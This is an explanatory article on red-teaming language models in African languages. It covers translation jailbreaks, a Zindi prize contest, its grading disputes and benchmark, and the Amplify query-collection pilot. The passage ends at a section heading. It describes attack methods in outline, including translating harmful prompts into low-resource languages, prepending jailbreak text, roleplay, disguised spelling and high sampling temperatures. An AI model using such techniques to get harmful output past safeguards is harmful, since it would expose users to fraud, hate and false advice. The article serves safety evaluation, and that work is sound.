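# Crowdsourced red-teaming of language models in African languages, code-switched speech and dialects

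## What red-teaming is, and why African languages pose a separate problem

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it fail, so that its developers learn of its failures before users encounter them. A tester writes an adversarial prompt, which is meant to elicit something the developers want the model to refuse, such as abuse aimed at an ethnic group or help with a fraud, and then reads the response. In crowdsourced red-teaming, many people outside the company write the prompts and label what went wrong. Most of the early work was in English. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and many of its people routinely mix them. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same request in Zulu.

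### How a model learns to refuse

A model gets its languages and knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing, much of it from the web. It learns to refuse requests later, in safety training. In a widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to score responses. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Companies often add filters that screen what users type and what the model returns.

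Red-teaming can supply the comparisons. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in open conversation. After each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a failure and produced the pairs that a preference model needs. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic published the resulting 38,961 attacks.

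The training seems to have worked, at least against the kinds of attack this crowd thought up. Models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while plain models showed no such trend. A cruder defence worked even better. The system generated sixteen responses and showed only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful, though these tended to be harmless because they were evasive.

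Ganguli and colleagues chose not to define "harmful" and left the judgement to the workers, about 50 of whom wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. The preference model therefore learned mostly from what a few dozen people in one country thought to try and what they found objectionable.

### Three outcomes

Each attempt produces a prompt, a response and one or more safety labels. A safety label is a judgement about whether the prompt or response is harmful, what category of harm it belongs to, or which technique the attacker used. Suppose testers send a model 100 adversarial prompts in some language and sort the responses as follows (the numbers are invented).

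| What the model does | Responses | Name of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly declines | 60 | Refusal rate: 60% |
| Gives a harmful response | 15 | Attack success rate: 15% |
| Neither | 25 | Deflection: 25% |

Deflection usually means that the model did not understand the prompt, and it makes the other two rates harder to interpret. The attack success rate is 15% overall, but the model gave harmful help in a fifth of the 75 cases where it either refused or gave harmful help. If next year's version understands the language better, it will no longer deflect the other 25 prompts, but these counts don't show whether it will refuse them.

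### Translation as an attack

In October 2023 two research groups reported that people could get past GPT-4's refusals just by translating the prompt. Translation alone works far less well on later models. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tried it on seven of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful responses more than 10% of the time in any language. Even so, much of the later testing builds on the 2023 studies' methods.

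Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from the English test set AdvBench into twelve languages and sent them to gpt-4-0613. They then translated the responses back into English and labelled them by hand as BYPASS (attack success), REJECT (refusal) or UNCLEAR (deflection). The attack success rate was 0.96% in English and 53.08% in Zulu, the only sub-Saharan language in the set. In Zulu, 17.12% of responses were refusals and 29.80% were deflections. The study's headline figure of 79% counts a prompt as successful if it worked in *any* of four languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani), so it applies to an attacker who can try all four but overstates the success rate for someone using only Zulu.

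In some deflections, GPT-4 named the language of the prompt and translated it into English, or took a request for a computer script as a request for a stage play. Deflections also distort the ranking of languages by attack success rate. Hmong had a rate of only 28.85%, lower than Zulu's, but two thirds of the Hmong responses were deflections. Of the rest, 86% were harmful, compared with 76% for Zulu. Either GPT-4 understood less Hmong or Google Translate had garbled the prompts, but Yong and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.

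The second group, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), dealt with the translation problem in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* by paying native speakers to translate their prompts. Their test set, MultiJail, has 315 English prompts, 300 of which come from the attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote. The prompts were translated into nine languages, of which only Swahili is sub-Saharan. GPT-4-0613 gave unsafe responses to 0.95% of the English prompts, to 3.60% on average in three high-resource languages and to 10.16% in three low-resource ones. For GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, the model then behind ChatGPT, the figures were 0.63%, 4.34% and 14.92%.

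Deng and colleagues also put a well-known English jailbreak instruction (text written to get a model to bypass its safeguards) in front of each prompt. GPT-4's unsafe rate rose to 40.71% across the nine languages and to 28.25% in English. Most of that increase came from the instruction, and the choice of language added a smaller amount.

Both groups tested the same version of GPT-4, but one found 53% and the other about 10%, probably in large part because they picked different languages. The results nearly agree for Bengali, which both studies included, at 13.27% for Yong and colleagues and 12.7% for Deng and colleagues, though the prompts and graders differed. Yong and colleagues classed Bengali as mid-resource, while Deng and colleagues classed it as low-resource.

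A low-resource language is one with little digital text or few tools for training and testing models, however many people speak it, so even Bengali, with some 285 million native speakers, can count as one. Issaka, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The African Languages Lab* that the term has no settled definition. Deng and colleagues counted a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Marx and Dunaiski put Swahili and Afrikaans at 0.0095% each and Zulu at 0.0011%, so Swahili's share is about a tenth of that threshold and Zulu's about a ninetieth. An average over Bengali, Swahili and Javanese is therefore weak evidence about Zulu, and weaker still about languages with even less text.

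### Why English refusals may not carry over

The usual explanation is that the two stages of training cover different languages. Pre-training uses text from all over the web, including some Zulu and Hausa, and the model learns enough to answer questions in those languages. Safety training has relied mostly on English examples. Yong and colleagues call the result mismatched generalization, because the model's abilities extend to more languages than its refusal training does. They cautioned that they had shown how translation gets past GPT-4's safeguards but not why, since outsiders cannot inspect its training data.

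*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, most of which attribute weaker safety in these languages to uneven pre-training. A model that has seen little of a language represents it poorly, so later training to refuse harmful requests works less well. One of the reviewed studies, by Shen and colleagues (2024), found that safety training helped mainly in languages that were already well represented. Tokenization adds to the problem. Models read text in fragments, and when a language has complex word formation or an uncommon script, they tend to split its words into a larger number of less meaningful fragments. There is also very little preference data from native speakers.

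Training a model further on a language does not necessarily fix this. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), also in the review, found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when all the new data is benign. Adapting a model to an African language carries this risk.

Still, some refusal behaviour seems to transfer between English and other languages. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues (2026), also cited in the review, found that refusals in different safety-trained languages share a common direction in a model's internal representations. The 2023 results are consistent with partial transfer, since GPT-4 still refused 17% of the Zulu prompts, and Deng and colleagues found low unsafe rates in several languages other than English. The amount of transfer has to be measured for each language and model.

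Some harms also have no English counterpart. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, when asked in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A tester who translates American prompts into Hausa would be unlikely to ask about those products.

### Translation, code-switching, dialects and creoles

*Translation* puts a whole prompt into another language, as Yong and colleagues did with Zulu. *Code-switching* means using two or more languages within one conversation or sentence. For example, a speaker in Lagos might ask "Where is the nearest clinic?" in English but use the Yoruba word for "clinic". Chamisa (2026), writing for the news site Global Voices, reports on fieldwork in six African countries in which a single Yoruba word in an English prompt produced mistranslations or unrelated answers, though the article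 does not name the models.

*Dialect mixing* combines varieties of a single language. These can be regional or social varieties, or a standard and a non-standard form, as when someone in Cairo starts the question in the formal Arabic of newspapers and finishes it in Egyptian Arabic. A *creole*, such as Nigerian Pidgin, is a full language that grew out of contact between other languages. A person who asks for the clinic in Pidgin is not mixing languages, even if many of the words look English.

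These differences determine what a red-team test measures. Machine-translating a harmful prompt imitates an outsider looking for a loophole. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that code-switching is an everyday norm in Africa, so a model that fails on sentences that mix languages is failing on ordinary writing, whether or not anyone means to attack it.

### How many African languages models handle well

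Language models support few African languages, though the exact number depends on what one counts. In *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2025) found 42 African languages with some support, and only four (Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy) that every multilingual model in their count supported. Those numbers describe older and smaller models such as mBERT and mT5, though people often repeat them as if they described chatbots. Hussen and colleagues found no clear documentation of which languages the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 supported.

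A newer assessment comes from Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) sorted 58 languages by the amount of web text, the quality of machine translation, the number of speakers and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. They rated 15 as "fully ready" for safety benchmarks, 10 as "mostly ready" and 33 as "emerging", and put all the others in a fourth group that needs foundational support. They rated Nigerian Pidgin and Egyptian Arabic fully ready, Tunisian Arabic mostly ready and Moroccan Arabic emerging.

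"Ready" here means that researchers have enough to build a test with, not that models do well. In results that Azime and colleagues compiled on seven language tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages. GPT-4o usually replied in Swahili to a Swahili prompt, but with Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara it often failed or replied in English.

Those are old models now, and for the biggest languages the gap in ability has nearly closed. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page reports scores on a broad knowledge test as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 87.0% in Yoruba. The table includes no other sub-Saharan languages, and the test doesn't measure refusal. If these models understand Yoruba this well, they should deflect far fewer Yoruba prompts than GPT-4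 deflected in Zulu, so safety would depend more on the models refusing harmful requests.

Safety research rarely covers the least-resourced languages. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the datasets in 43 papers and found that 89.7% included at least one language from the best-resourced class, while only 7.7% included any from the least-resourced. Even a language that is included may be covered poorly. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined a multilingual dataset whose Hausa portion fell below the translation-quality threshold its creators had set, although the Swahili portion, produced by the same process, passed comfortably.

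## An open prize contest: the African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge

In spring 2026, Zindi, a company that hosts data-science competitions, ran a contest open to anyone to try to fill part of this gap. The GSMA, an association of mobile network operators, supported it. Entrants wrote adversarial prompts in African languages, tried them on language models built for African languages, and labelled the failures. They submitted 42,329 attacks, and the organisers turned 4,216 of them into the African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark.

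GSMA (2026) announced the contest on 4 March and promised a reusable set of tests covering under-represented languages and code-switched text. The benchmark is large, but four languages account for more than three quarters of it. The organisers kept only successful attacks, so nobody can use the benchmark to calculate how often the attacked models fail.

### Dates and rules

According to GSMA's announcement, the contest started that same day. The contest's own page, Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026), lists the start date as 20 March, a month before entries closed on 19 April. Zindi planned to reveal the results on 1 May, then moved the date to 22 May and later to 29 May. The benchmark came out on 29 July, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026).

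People could enter alone or in teams of up to four. They could upload up to five files a day and 50 in total. Prizes totaled $5,000, with $2,000 for first place and $400 for fifth. Of the 1,219 people who joined, 320 took part.

Much of the rulebook fits a prediction contest, in which entrants build a model and the host checks its predictions against hidden answers. For example, Zindi told entrants to fix their random seeds and reserved most of "the test dataset" for a private leaderboard (70% in one paragraph of the rules and 80% in another). A red-teaming contest has no hidden answers, so someone has to read each entry and decide whether the response is harmful and whether the model really produced it. Most of the later disputes were about those two decisions.

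### What an entry contained

Participants uploaded plain text files, each with one or more attacks. An attack consisted of an adversarial prompt in the original language, the same prompt in English, the model's response, and labels for the risk category and attack type, which came from lists supplied by Zindi. For example, a Hausa prompt that used a fictional story to get false health advice might have the risk category "misinformation" and the attack type "roleplay".

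In this design, the attacker is also the first labeller. This makes labelling cheap and ensures that the first labeller reads the language and knows what the prompt was meant to do. But attackers who want a prize have a reason to label a doubtful response as a failure.

The English version lets a reviewer who doesn't know Hausa follow the entry. A researcher could also run both versions on the same model to see whether it refuses more often in English. The contest did not ask participants to do this, so an entry can show that a model gave a harmful response in Hausa, but not that it would have refused in English.

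### The target models

Participants attacked freely downloadable models rather than the large commercial models most people know. Zindi assigned one of six such models to each of 18 languages. All six are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

| Target model | Assigned languages | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Pawa-Gemma-Swahili-2B | Swahili | Chat model |
| N-ATLaS | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba | Chat model |
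| Amharic_LLAMA_our_data | Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya | Text generator |
| InkubaLM-0.4B | Afrikaans, Zulu | Text generator |
| AfroLM | Fulfulde, Lingala, Malagasy, Pulaar, Serere, Shona, Wolof | Text encoder |
| abena-base-akuapem-twi-cased | Akan | Text encoder |

AfroLM and the Akan model are text encoders, so they cannot hold a conversation or answer a request for advice. A chat model writes a reply piece by piece, whereas a text encoder turns text into numbers that other software can use, for instance to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Its developers train it by hiding words in sentences and having it guess them, so it might fill the gap in "The clinic is ___ the market" with "near".

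*AfroLM* (Dossou, Tonja and colleagues, 2022) lists filling in hidden words as the model's task and reports tests on finding names in text and classifying topics and sentiment. The model's files, published by bonadossou as *afrolm_active_learning*, are tagged "Fill-Mask" for the same task. Ghana-NLP's *abena-base-akuapem-twi-cased*, which belongs to the BERT family of encoders, has the same tag. A programmer can get text from an encoder by making it fill one blank after another, but the output would not answer a question.

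Eight of the 18 languages therefore had an assigned target that could neither help with a harmful request nor refuse it. AfroLM was also a poor choice for Fulfulde, Pulaar, Serere and Malagasy, which are not among its 23 training languages. It was trained on Shona, Lingala and Wolof, and on Nigerian Pidgin, which the contest left out although Masakhane's readiness report put Pidgin in its top group for safety benchmarks.

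The text generators have similar gaps. EthioNLP's *Amharic_LLAMA_our_data* is tagged only for Amharic, but Zindi also assigned it Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. Lelapa AI's *InkubaLM-0.4B* covers Zulu and four other African languages, but not Afrikaans. Only six of the 18 languages (Swahili, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Amharic and Zulu) had a text-generating target whose page lists the language.

A further problem is that Lelapa AI describes no chat or safety training for InkubaLM, a tiny model with 0.4 billion parameters. In the sample code, the model continues the sentence "Today I planned to". A model like this will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Because nobody built a safeguard into InkubaLM, a harmful continuation in Zulu does not show that one failed.

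Even the two chat models have little documented safety training. Sartify's *PAWA* describes training Google's small Gemma-2-2B model on 3 billion more tokens (word fragments) of Swahili, then using instruction examples and direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model directly from pairs of better and worse responses. Sartify says the last step was meant to make responses consistent, and it does not mention refusals. The Nigerian company Awarri Technologies made N-ATLaS for a federal government initiative by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3 8B on about 392 million tokens of instructions and responses. Its *N-ATLaS-LLM* reports that toxic content was filtered out of the training data, but lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as future work.

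GPT-4 refused reliably in English in the 2023 studies, but nobody has established that the contest's target models do the same. Attacks in the contest may therefore succeed because the models had little safety training in any language, rather than because of a gap between English and African languages.

The targets also differ from the AI systems serving millions in banking, healthcare and government that Zindi mentions in its contest description. Awarri Technologies limits N-ATLaS to projects with at most 1,000 active users unless they buy a commercial licence. Finding the model's weaknesses early is still worthwhile because the government backs it and developers may build on it, but the results don't transfer to the chatbots that most Africans use today.

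### From 42,329 attacks to 4,216 tests

After the contest closed, a Zindi staff member who posts under the name meganomaly (2026), in *Final Scores Are Live*, set out how the organisers had processed the entries:

1. They checked each attack for a valid structure, a supported language and target model, and complete labels, and removed those that failed.
2. They removed duplicates with software that compares prompts by meaning, in several languages. It looked for repeats within a file, near-identical variants across files and copies of Zindi's own sample attacks.
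3. Several LLM judges (language models that grade other models' responses) scored each remaining attack out of 20. The rubric covered the validity of the attack, the evidence that the model had failed, the accuracy of the labels, and how non-trivial or culturally specific the attack was. The judges were Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, with Claude Sonnet to settle disagreements.
4. They ran the attacks again. A prompt counted only if the target model reliably gave the harmful response again, so refusals and garbled output dropped out.
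5. For the leaderboard, they chose the strongest file from each participant or team and ignored the rest.

If two people independently wrote the same attack, both got credit on the leaderboard, but the benchmark includes it only once.

Software that compares prompts by meaning across languages will place a Swahili prompt close to its Hausa translation. If the organisers treated such pairs as duplicates, they may have thrown out tests that would have shown how one model handles the same request in two languages. meganomaly does not mention translations.

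The 4,216 surviving attacks are 10.0% of the 42,329 submitted. The submitted total is inflated by repeated uploads, so this percentage is not the share of attacks that broke a model. Participants uploaded 4,010 files, about 12.5 each, with an average of 10.6 attacks per file, and many of these files were revisions of earlier ones. For example, a participant who writes 10 attacks and uploads them 12 times with small corrections adds 120 to the total. At most 10 of those can survive the removal of duplicates, so the survival rate would be 8% even if all 10 attacks worked.

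So resubmission alone could account for most of the drop. meganomaly reports that removing duplicates eliminated "thousands" of prompts but gives no count for any step, so it is unclear how many attacks failed because the model refused, because the judges marked them down, or because the response did not recur.

The benchmark includes attacks from 307 of the 320 participants, an average of 13.7 each. The average file contained fewer attacks than that even before filtering, so either people's best files were longer than usual or the organisers used several files per person.

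### How the final score worked

The leaderboard score combined four components: quality (55%), diversity (20%), reproducibility (15%) and effort (10%). To illustrate the weights, suppose each component runs from 0 to 100 and two people enter the contest. Amina submits excellent attacks, all in Swahili and all using roleplay. Thabo's attacks are a little weaker and less reliable, but they cover four languages and many techniques.

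| Component | Weight | Amina | Thabo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 55% | 90 | 80 |
| Diversity | 20% | 30 | 90 |
| Reproducibility | 15% | 100 | 80 |
| Effort | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| Final score | | 75.5 | 79.0 |

Thabo wins because a 60-point lead in diversity is worth 12 points in the final score, while Amina's leads in quality and reproducibility are worth only 5.5 and 3. This weighting seems sensible for organisers who want a varied benchmark rather than many versions of the same attack.

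Zindi listed six criteria on the contest page without weights, so participants could not use the page to plan around these numbers. Two of the six, consistency across languages or models and clear formatting, are missing from the final 20-point rubric. Zindi had told participants in March that it would reward diversity, but it never explained what "effort" measured.

### Disputes over invented responses and grading

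Participants questioned the grading within days. On 24 March, four days after the start, *Scoring Update* (meganomaly, 2026) announced a new version of the automatic evaluator. It would check more strictly whether a response was plausible for the target model, award points for "execution authenticity", and stop duplicates from raising a score. Zindi would re-score everything already submitted.

One participant replied that they had tested the system with an invented model response, which had passed. They did not make clear whether this was before or after the change. Another participant, Koleshjr, asked whether Zindi was running the prompts at all. If it was only reading the uploaded files, people could edit the responses by hand and climb the leaderboard. Koleshjr proposed that Zindi run every prompt on its own servers and score only the resulting output.

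That proposal addresses the underlying problem that evaluators see only the uploaded text. They can judge whether a response looks real, but a careful forger will write one that does. The contest's small models made forgery harder to spot, because their genuine output is often clumsy and a grader has little sense of what to expect.

Koleshjr made the opposite complaint, that the evaluator was marking people down for grammar and formatting. This could penalise attacks on the models the contest was meant to examine, since many open African models write less fluently. Joseph Gitau, another participant, reported that genuine model failures had scored zero, and blamed the special characters in the prompts. Attackers often disguise spelling to get past a model's safeguards, so if Gitau was right, the evaluator was rejecting a real type of attack as a formatting error.

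Zindi raised the submission limit to make up for the mid-contest change. On 13 April, six days before the contest closed, meganomaly (2026) promised in *Feedback on Final Evaluation* that the organisers would rerun the attacks on the target models and count only failures that recurred. The organisers would also look beyond the top 10 or 20 on the leaderboard, and humans would carry out the final evaluation, "not just the evaluator". The post did not address the complaints about formatting.

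By contrast, the description that Zindi published on 29 May names three LLM judges and no human graders. People may still have checked some of the judges' work, but meganomaly does not mention it or explain the change. The workload may be part of the reason. At five minutes each, reading just the 4,216 attacks in the final benchmark would take about 350 hours, and the readers would have to know 18 languages between them. The change matters because LLM judges may understand some of these languages poorly. The organisers also counted one file per participant, where the April post had promised two.

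Rerunning the attacks is the organisers' best defence against forged responses. If a participant invents a response to a prompt that the model actually refuses, the second run exposes it. If the prompt does work, it belongs in the benchmark even if the submitted response was invented. But the second run produces new text, in Yoruba or Amharic, and a person or a model has to decide whether it is harmful. If LLM judges also assessed this text, their mistakes affected both checks.

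The result also depends on the model's settings. Under the April post, a participant called Brainiac asked which software version, numerical precision and temperature Zindi would use. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each piece of text. At zero it always picks the likeliest one, and at higher values it more often picks an unlikely one, so a model that usually refuses will sometimes comply. The May description mentions only "controlled evaluation settings". Another team cannot repeat the check without knowing the values and how many repeat runs the organisers required.

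The Akan tests are the hardest to reconcile with this procedure. They make up 3.2% of the benchmark, or about 135 tests. Each should have passed a second run on its target model, but the model assigned to Akan cannot reply to a prompt. Zindi allowed participants to combine languages and models, so they may have used their Akan prompts on N-ATLaS or another chat model. Neither GSMA nor Zindi has given a breakdown by model, so it's hard to know what the Akan tests measured.

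### Which languages the benchmark covers

GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* gives shares for the eight most common languages. The numbers of tests below follow from those shares.

| Language | Share of benchmark | Approximate number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 33.4% | 1,408 |
| Hausa | 21.6% | 911 |
| Yoruba | 14.1% | 594 |
| Igbo | 9.3% | 392 |
| Zulu | 6.4% | 270 |
| Afrikaans | 3.7% | 156 |
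| Amharic | 3.3% | 139 |
| Akan | 3.2% | 135 |
| Everything else | 5.0% | 211 |

These eight languages account for 95% of the tests, and tech.africa mistakenly reported them as the whole benchmark. The other ten are Fulfulde, Lingala, Malagasy, Oromo, Pulaar, Serere, Shona, Somali, Tigrinya and Wolof. If the remaining 211 tests were split equally, each of these languages would have about 21, little more than one for each of the benchmark's 16 risk categories. With 21 tests, one more failure changes a model's score for that language by almost five percentage points.

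The distribution of tests closely follows the target models. Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo are the four languages with a working chat model, and they account for 78.4% of the tests. Amharic has tens of millions of speakers but received fewer tests than Afrikaans. Seven of the ten languages with the fewest tests had AfroLM as their target. Participants' own languages must have mattered as well, but the organisers have not published where participants came from. A participant who tried to attack the model assigned to Wolof would have found that it could not answer, a problem the diversity bonus could not fix.

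Code-switching was one of the aims in the launch announcement, but code-switched prompts are harder to find in the benchmark. meganomaly describes it as 18 languages plus "multilingual/code-switched variants", without a count. If the organisers gave mixed prompts their own label, they all fall within the last 5% and number at most about 211. If the organisers labelled mixed Swahili-English prompts as Swahili, for example, there could be many more, but a user would need the data itself to find them. The targets were not well suited to testing code-switching either. The terms of use for N-ATLaS, which also cover a set of speech-recognition models, list limited handling of code-switching as a known weakness.

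Coverage of harms is more even. Harmful instructions (14.5%) and illegal activity (13.0%) are the largest categories, followed by misinformation and cybersecurity at 9.3% each and unsafe medical advice at 7.7%. Bias, violence and hate each make up between 6% and 7%.

The benchmark lists 39 attack techniques, and most of the common ones are familiar from red-teaming in English. Roleplay accounts for 12.9%, indirect requests for 10.4% and hypothetical scenarios for 9.7%. Among the seven most common, only "translation pivot" (6.5%) has a name that refers to language. Participants seem mostly to have carried known techniques into new languages. That is useful to test and probably what many real attackers would do, but it leaves open whether models have weaknesses specific to African languages that English-speaking testers would not think of.

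### A benchmark made only of successes

The pipeline removed every attack that the target model refused or failed to understand. In the previous section's invented example of 100 prompts, it would keep at most the 15 that drew harmful responses. Someone who received only those 15 could not tell whether the tester had tried 20 prompts or 2,000.

One participant's report shows how easily this can mislead. Yehoshua (2026), in *Probing the Safety Frontier of African-Language LLMs*, describes 15 attacks, 11 in Swahili and the other four in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Yehoshua ran each prompt up to three times and counted an attack as confirmed if at least two of three runs gave a harmful response. Twelve attacks succeeded in all three runs, and the other three succeeded in two. Yehoshua concludes that well-known jailbreaks "retain near-full effectiveness" when translated into African languages.

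The conclusion doesn't follow, because Yehoshua included only confirmed attacks, which had to succeed in at least two of three runs. Across the 15 attacks, 42 of 45 runs succeeded, or 93%, but the selection rule guaranteed at least 67%. The report does not give the number of prompts that Yehoshua tried and dropped. The published results would look the same if that number were five, meaning 75% of the prompts worked, or 135, meaning 10% did.

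Chance can add to the effect. A prompt that draws a harmful response in only 30% of runs will still succeed at least twice in three runs about 22% of the time (0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216). A tester who tried 100 such prompts would confirm about 22 of them, though each fails most of the time. Chance probably does not explain most of Yehoshua's results, since prompts that weak would rarely succeed in all three runs. The 12 perfect scores suggest that most of the attacks worked reliably on the models as Yehoshua ran them.

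Those conditions favoured the attacker, however. Yehoshua set the temperature to 0.90 to weaken the models' safety behaviour, and penalised repeated words to suppress repeated refusals. The sample code for N-ATLaS uses a temperature of 0.1. Yehoshua also ran compressed copies of the models, which store each parameter with less precision, and acknowledged that these may behave differently from the originals.

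The Swahili model may not have been the contest's target. Yehoshua calls it Pawa-Gemma-Swahili-2B but lists as its source a file that matches Skier8402's *gemma2-2b-swahili-it-Q8_0-GGUF*. The file's name suggests that it is a compressed copy of a different model, *Gemma2-2B-Swahili-IT*, which Eyembe made by fine-tuning Google's instruction-tuned Gemma on 67,017 Swahili examples. If so, 11 of the 15 attacks were on a model outside the contest. Rerunning them on the official target would show which ones fail there, which is another reason the organisers' own runs matter more than participants' reports.

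The report also has minor inconsistencies. The discussion refers to 17 attacks but the results have 15, and the findings describe two different Hausa attacks but the table counts one. More importantly, Yehoshua did not run the prompts in English. The report attributes the models' failures to safeguards that break down when a request is in a lower-resource language, but these models might have failed just as often in English.

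The report does show the kind of harm that local testers think of. Yehoshua got a model to write phishing messages about M-Pesa, the mobile payment service that about 33 million Kenyans use, and to invent statistics about Kenyan ethnic groups. Another attack produced extremist recruitment material that fitted conditions in the Sahel. Selection bias matters little here, because a single reproducible failure is enough to show developers that the problem exists.

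Keeping the failed attempts would have taken the organisers little effort. Anthropic kept both weak and strong attacks from its early exercise with American crowdworkers, so later researchers could compare how hard models were to attack. Zindi could have asked participants to log every prompt they tried. People competing for a prize might not have logged honestly, but running the prompts on Zindi's own servers, as Koleshjr had proposed, would have produced a complete record.

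### What a new model's score would mean

tech.africa rightly describes the benchmark as a body of test cases, not a scorecard. A developer could still run all 4,216 prompts on a new model and measure its attack success rate. That rate would be useful for comparing two new models, or two versions of one model. Including the original targets in the comparison would be unfair, since every prompt was selected because it succeeded against one of them.

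Comparing languages would be riskier. If participants used the assigned targets, a Swahili prompt had to get past a chat model that had at least gone through preference training to enter the benchmark, while a Zulu prompt had to get a harmful continuation out of InkubaLM, which even a crude attempt might do. The Zulu prompts may therefore be weaker attacks, and a new model could score better in Zulu than in Swahili for that reason alone. Its developers might wrongly conclude that it was safer in Zulu.

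The English translations offer a way around this. A developer can run each Zulu prompt and its English version on the same new model and compare the scores. If the translation is good, the two attacks are roughly equal in strength, so the difference in scores gives some indication of the language's effect.

Outsiders don't yet seem able to do any of this. The contest rules allow anyone to share and reuse the challenge data under a Creative Commons licence, and GSMA calls the benchmark reusable, but its announcement has no download link and there appears to be no public copy. The organisers may have reason to be cautious, since the file contains thousands of working attacks. The announcement also gives no results for current models, and no developer appears to have published any.

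## Exercises with recruited and trained participants

People chose whether to enter Zindi's contest and which languages to write in. An organiser can instead decide which subjects, places and languages to cover, then recruit and train people who know them before collecting prompts. Google researchers helped run all three African exercises described here, usually with local universities. Only one of the three collected prompts for language models, and it did not run those prompts on any model.

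### The Amplify Initiative

Google Research and Makerere University's AI Lab in Uganda piloted the Amplify Initiative, a platform for collecting local data, with researchers in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team trained 259 people, 155 of whom wrote 8,091 adversarial queries in seven languages, about 52 per person.

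The team picked seven domains in which a bad answer could do serious harm: health, education, employment, finance, law and human rights, culture and religion, and politics. It took the topics for most of these from international bodies, such as the World Health Organization for health and the International Labour Organization for work. It then sought professionals to match the topics, with midwives, nurses and physicians for health and teachers, accountants, lawyers or pastors for other domains. Senior professionals were often too busy, so the team recruited younger ones with advanced degrees and at least three years of work experience, and the quality of the queries dropped slightly.

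Each query was supposed to connect a theme with a social group. There were five themes (hate speech, stereotypes, misinformation, specialised advice and "public interest") and 13 sensitive characteristics:

- age, gender and sexual orientation
- race, ethnicity, tribe and nationality
- religion or belief
- disability, health status and body characteristics
- education level and income level

Some of these categories are hard to tell apart. The definitions of "ethnicity" and "tribe" both mention shared ancestry and language, so two careful people could label the same query differently.

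Contributors worked in an Android app that unlocked query writing only after they finished the training. They wrote each query and tagged it, choosing from topics in their own field. The app warned them if a query was off target or too close to an existing one. Reviewers who knew the language and region then checked whether the query was coherent, differed from the author's other queries, reflected local knowledge and had suitable tags. Reviewing was hard in Luganda and Igbo, which have few digital dictionaries or other tools to help a reviewer who doesn't speak them. Some queries also had the wrong language label, so the team had to identify their languages again.

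| Country | English queries | Queries in African languages | African-language share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 1,011 | 872 Akan | 46% |
| Malawi | 735 | 578 Chichewa | 44% |
| Nigeria | 1,132 | 338 Igbo, 336 Nigerian Pidgin | 37% |
| Uganda | 1,263 | 566 Luganda | 31% |
| Kenya | 1,162 | 98 Swahili | 8% |
| Total | 5,303 | 2,788 | 34% |

Almost two thirds of the queries are in English. Swahili has the fewest, though it is the largest language in Zindi's benchmark. Recruiting Kenyans evidently does not guarantee many Swahili queries, at least when the recruits are professionals who may well use English at work. The English queries tend to be about health, education and law, while the African-language ones tend to be about health, work, culture and religion. If a model did worse on the Akan queries than on the English ones, the subject matter could be part of the reason.

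Many of the queries read like questions from a worried relative or gossip repeated by a neighbour, and few resemble the jailbreaks in Zindi's contest. In one Chichewa query, the writer states that greeting a person with albinism drives people mad. In a Swahili one, the writer reports a belief that schooling is wasted on children with intellectual disabilities. The best response is probably to correct the false belief, since refusing to answer would leave it in place. The usual count of refusals and harmful responses therefore suits these queries poorly, and a grader would need to know what a good answer looks like.

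Contributors received payment or recognition, such as certificates and credit as "data authors", whom the paper lists by name. Rashid and colleagues do not give the rates of pay. Public credit is a decent reward for skilled work, but it may discourage frankness. Early in the pilot, some Ugandan participants feared repercussions for writing queries about sexual orientation. The app keeps no identifying information with the queries, which helps, but a nervous contributor might still avoid the subject. Many participants would have preferred to speak their queries rather than type them.

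### Turning the queries into a test: UbuntuGuard

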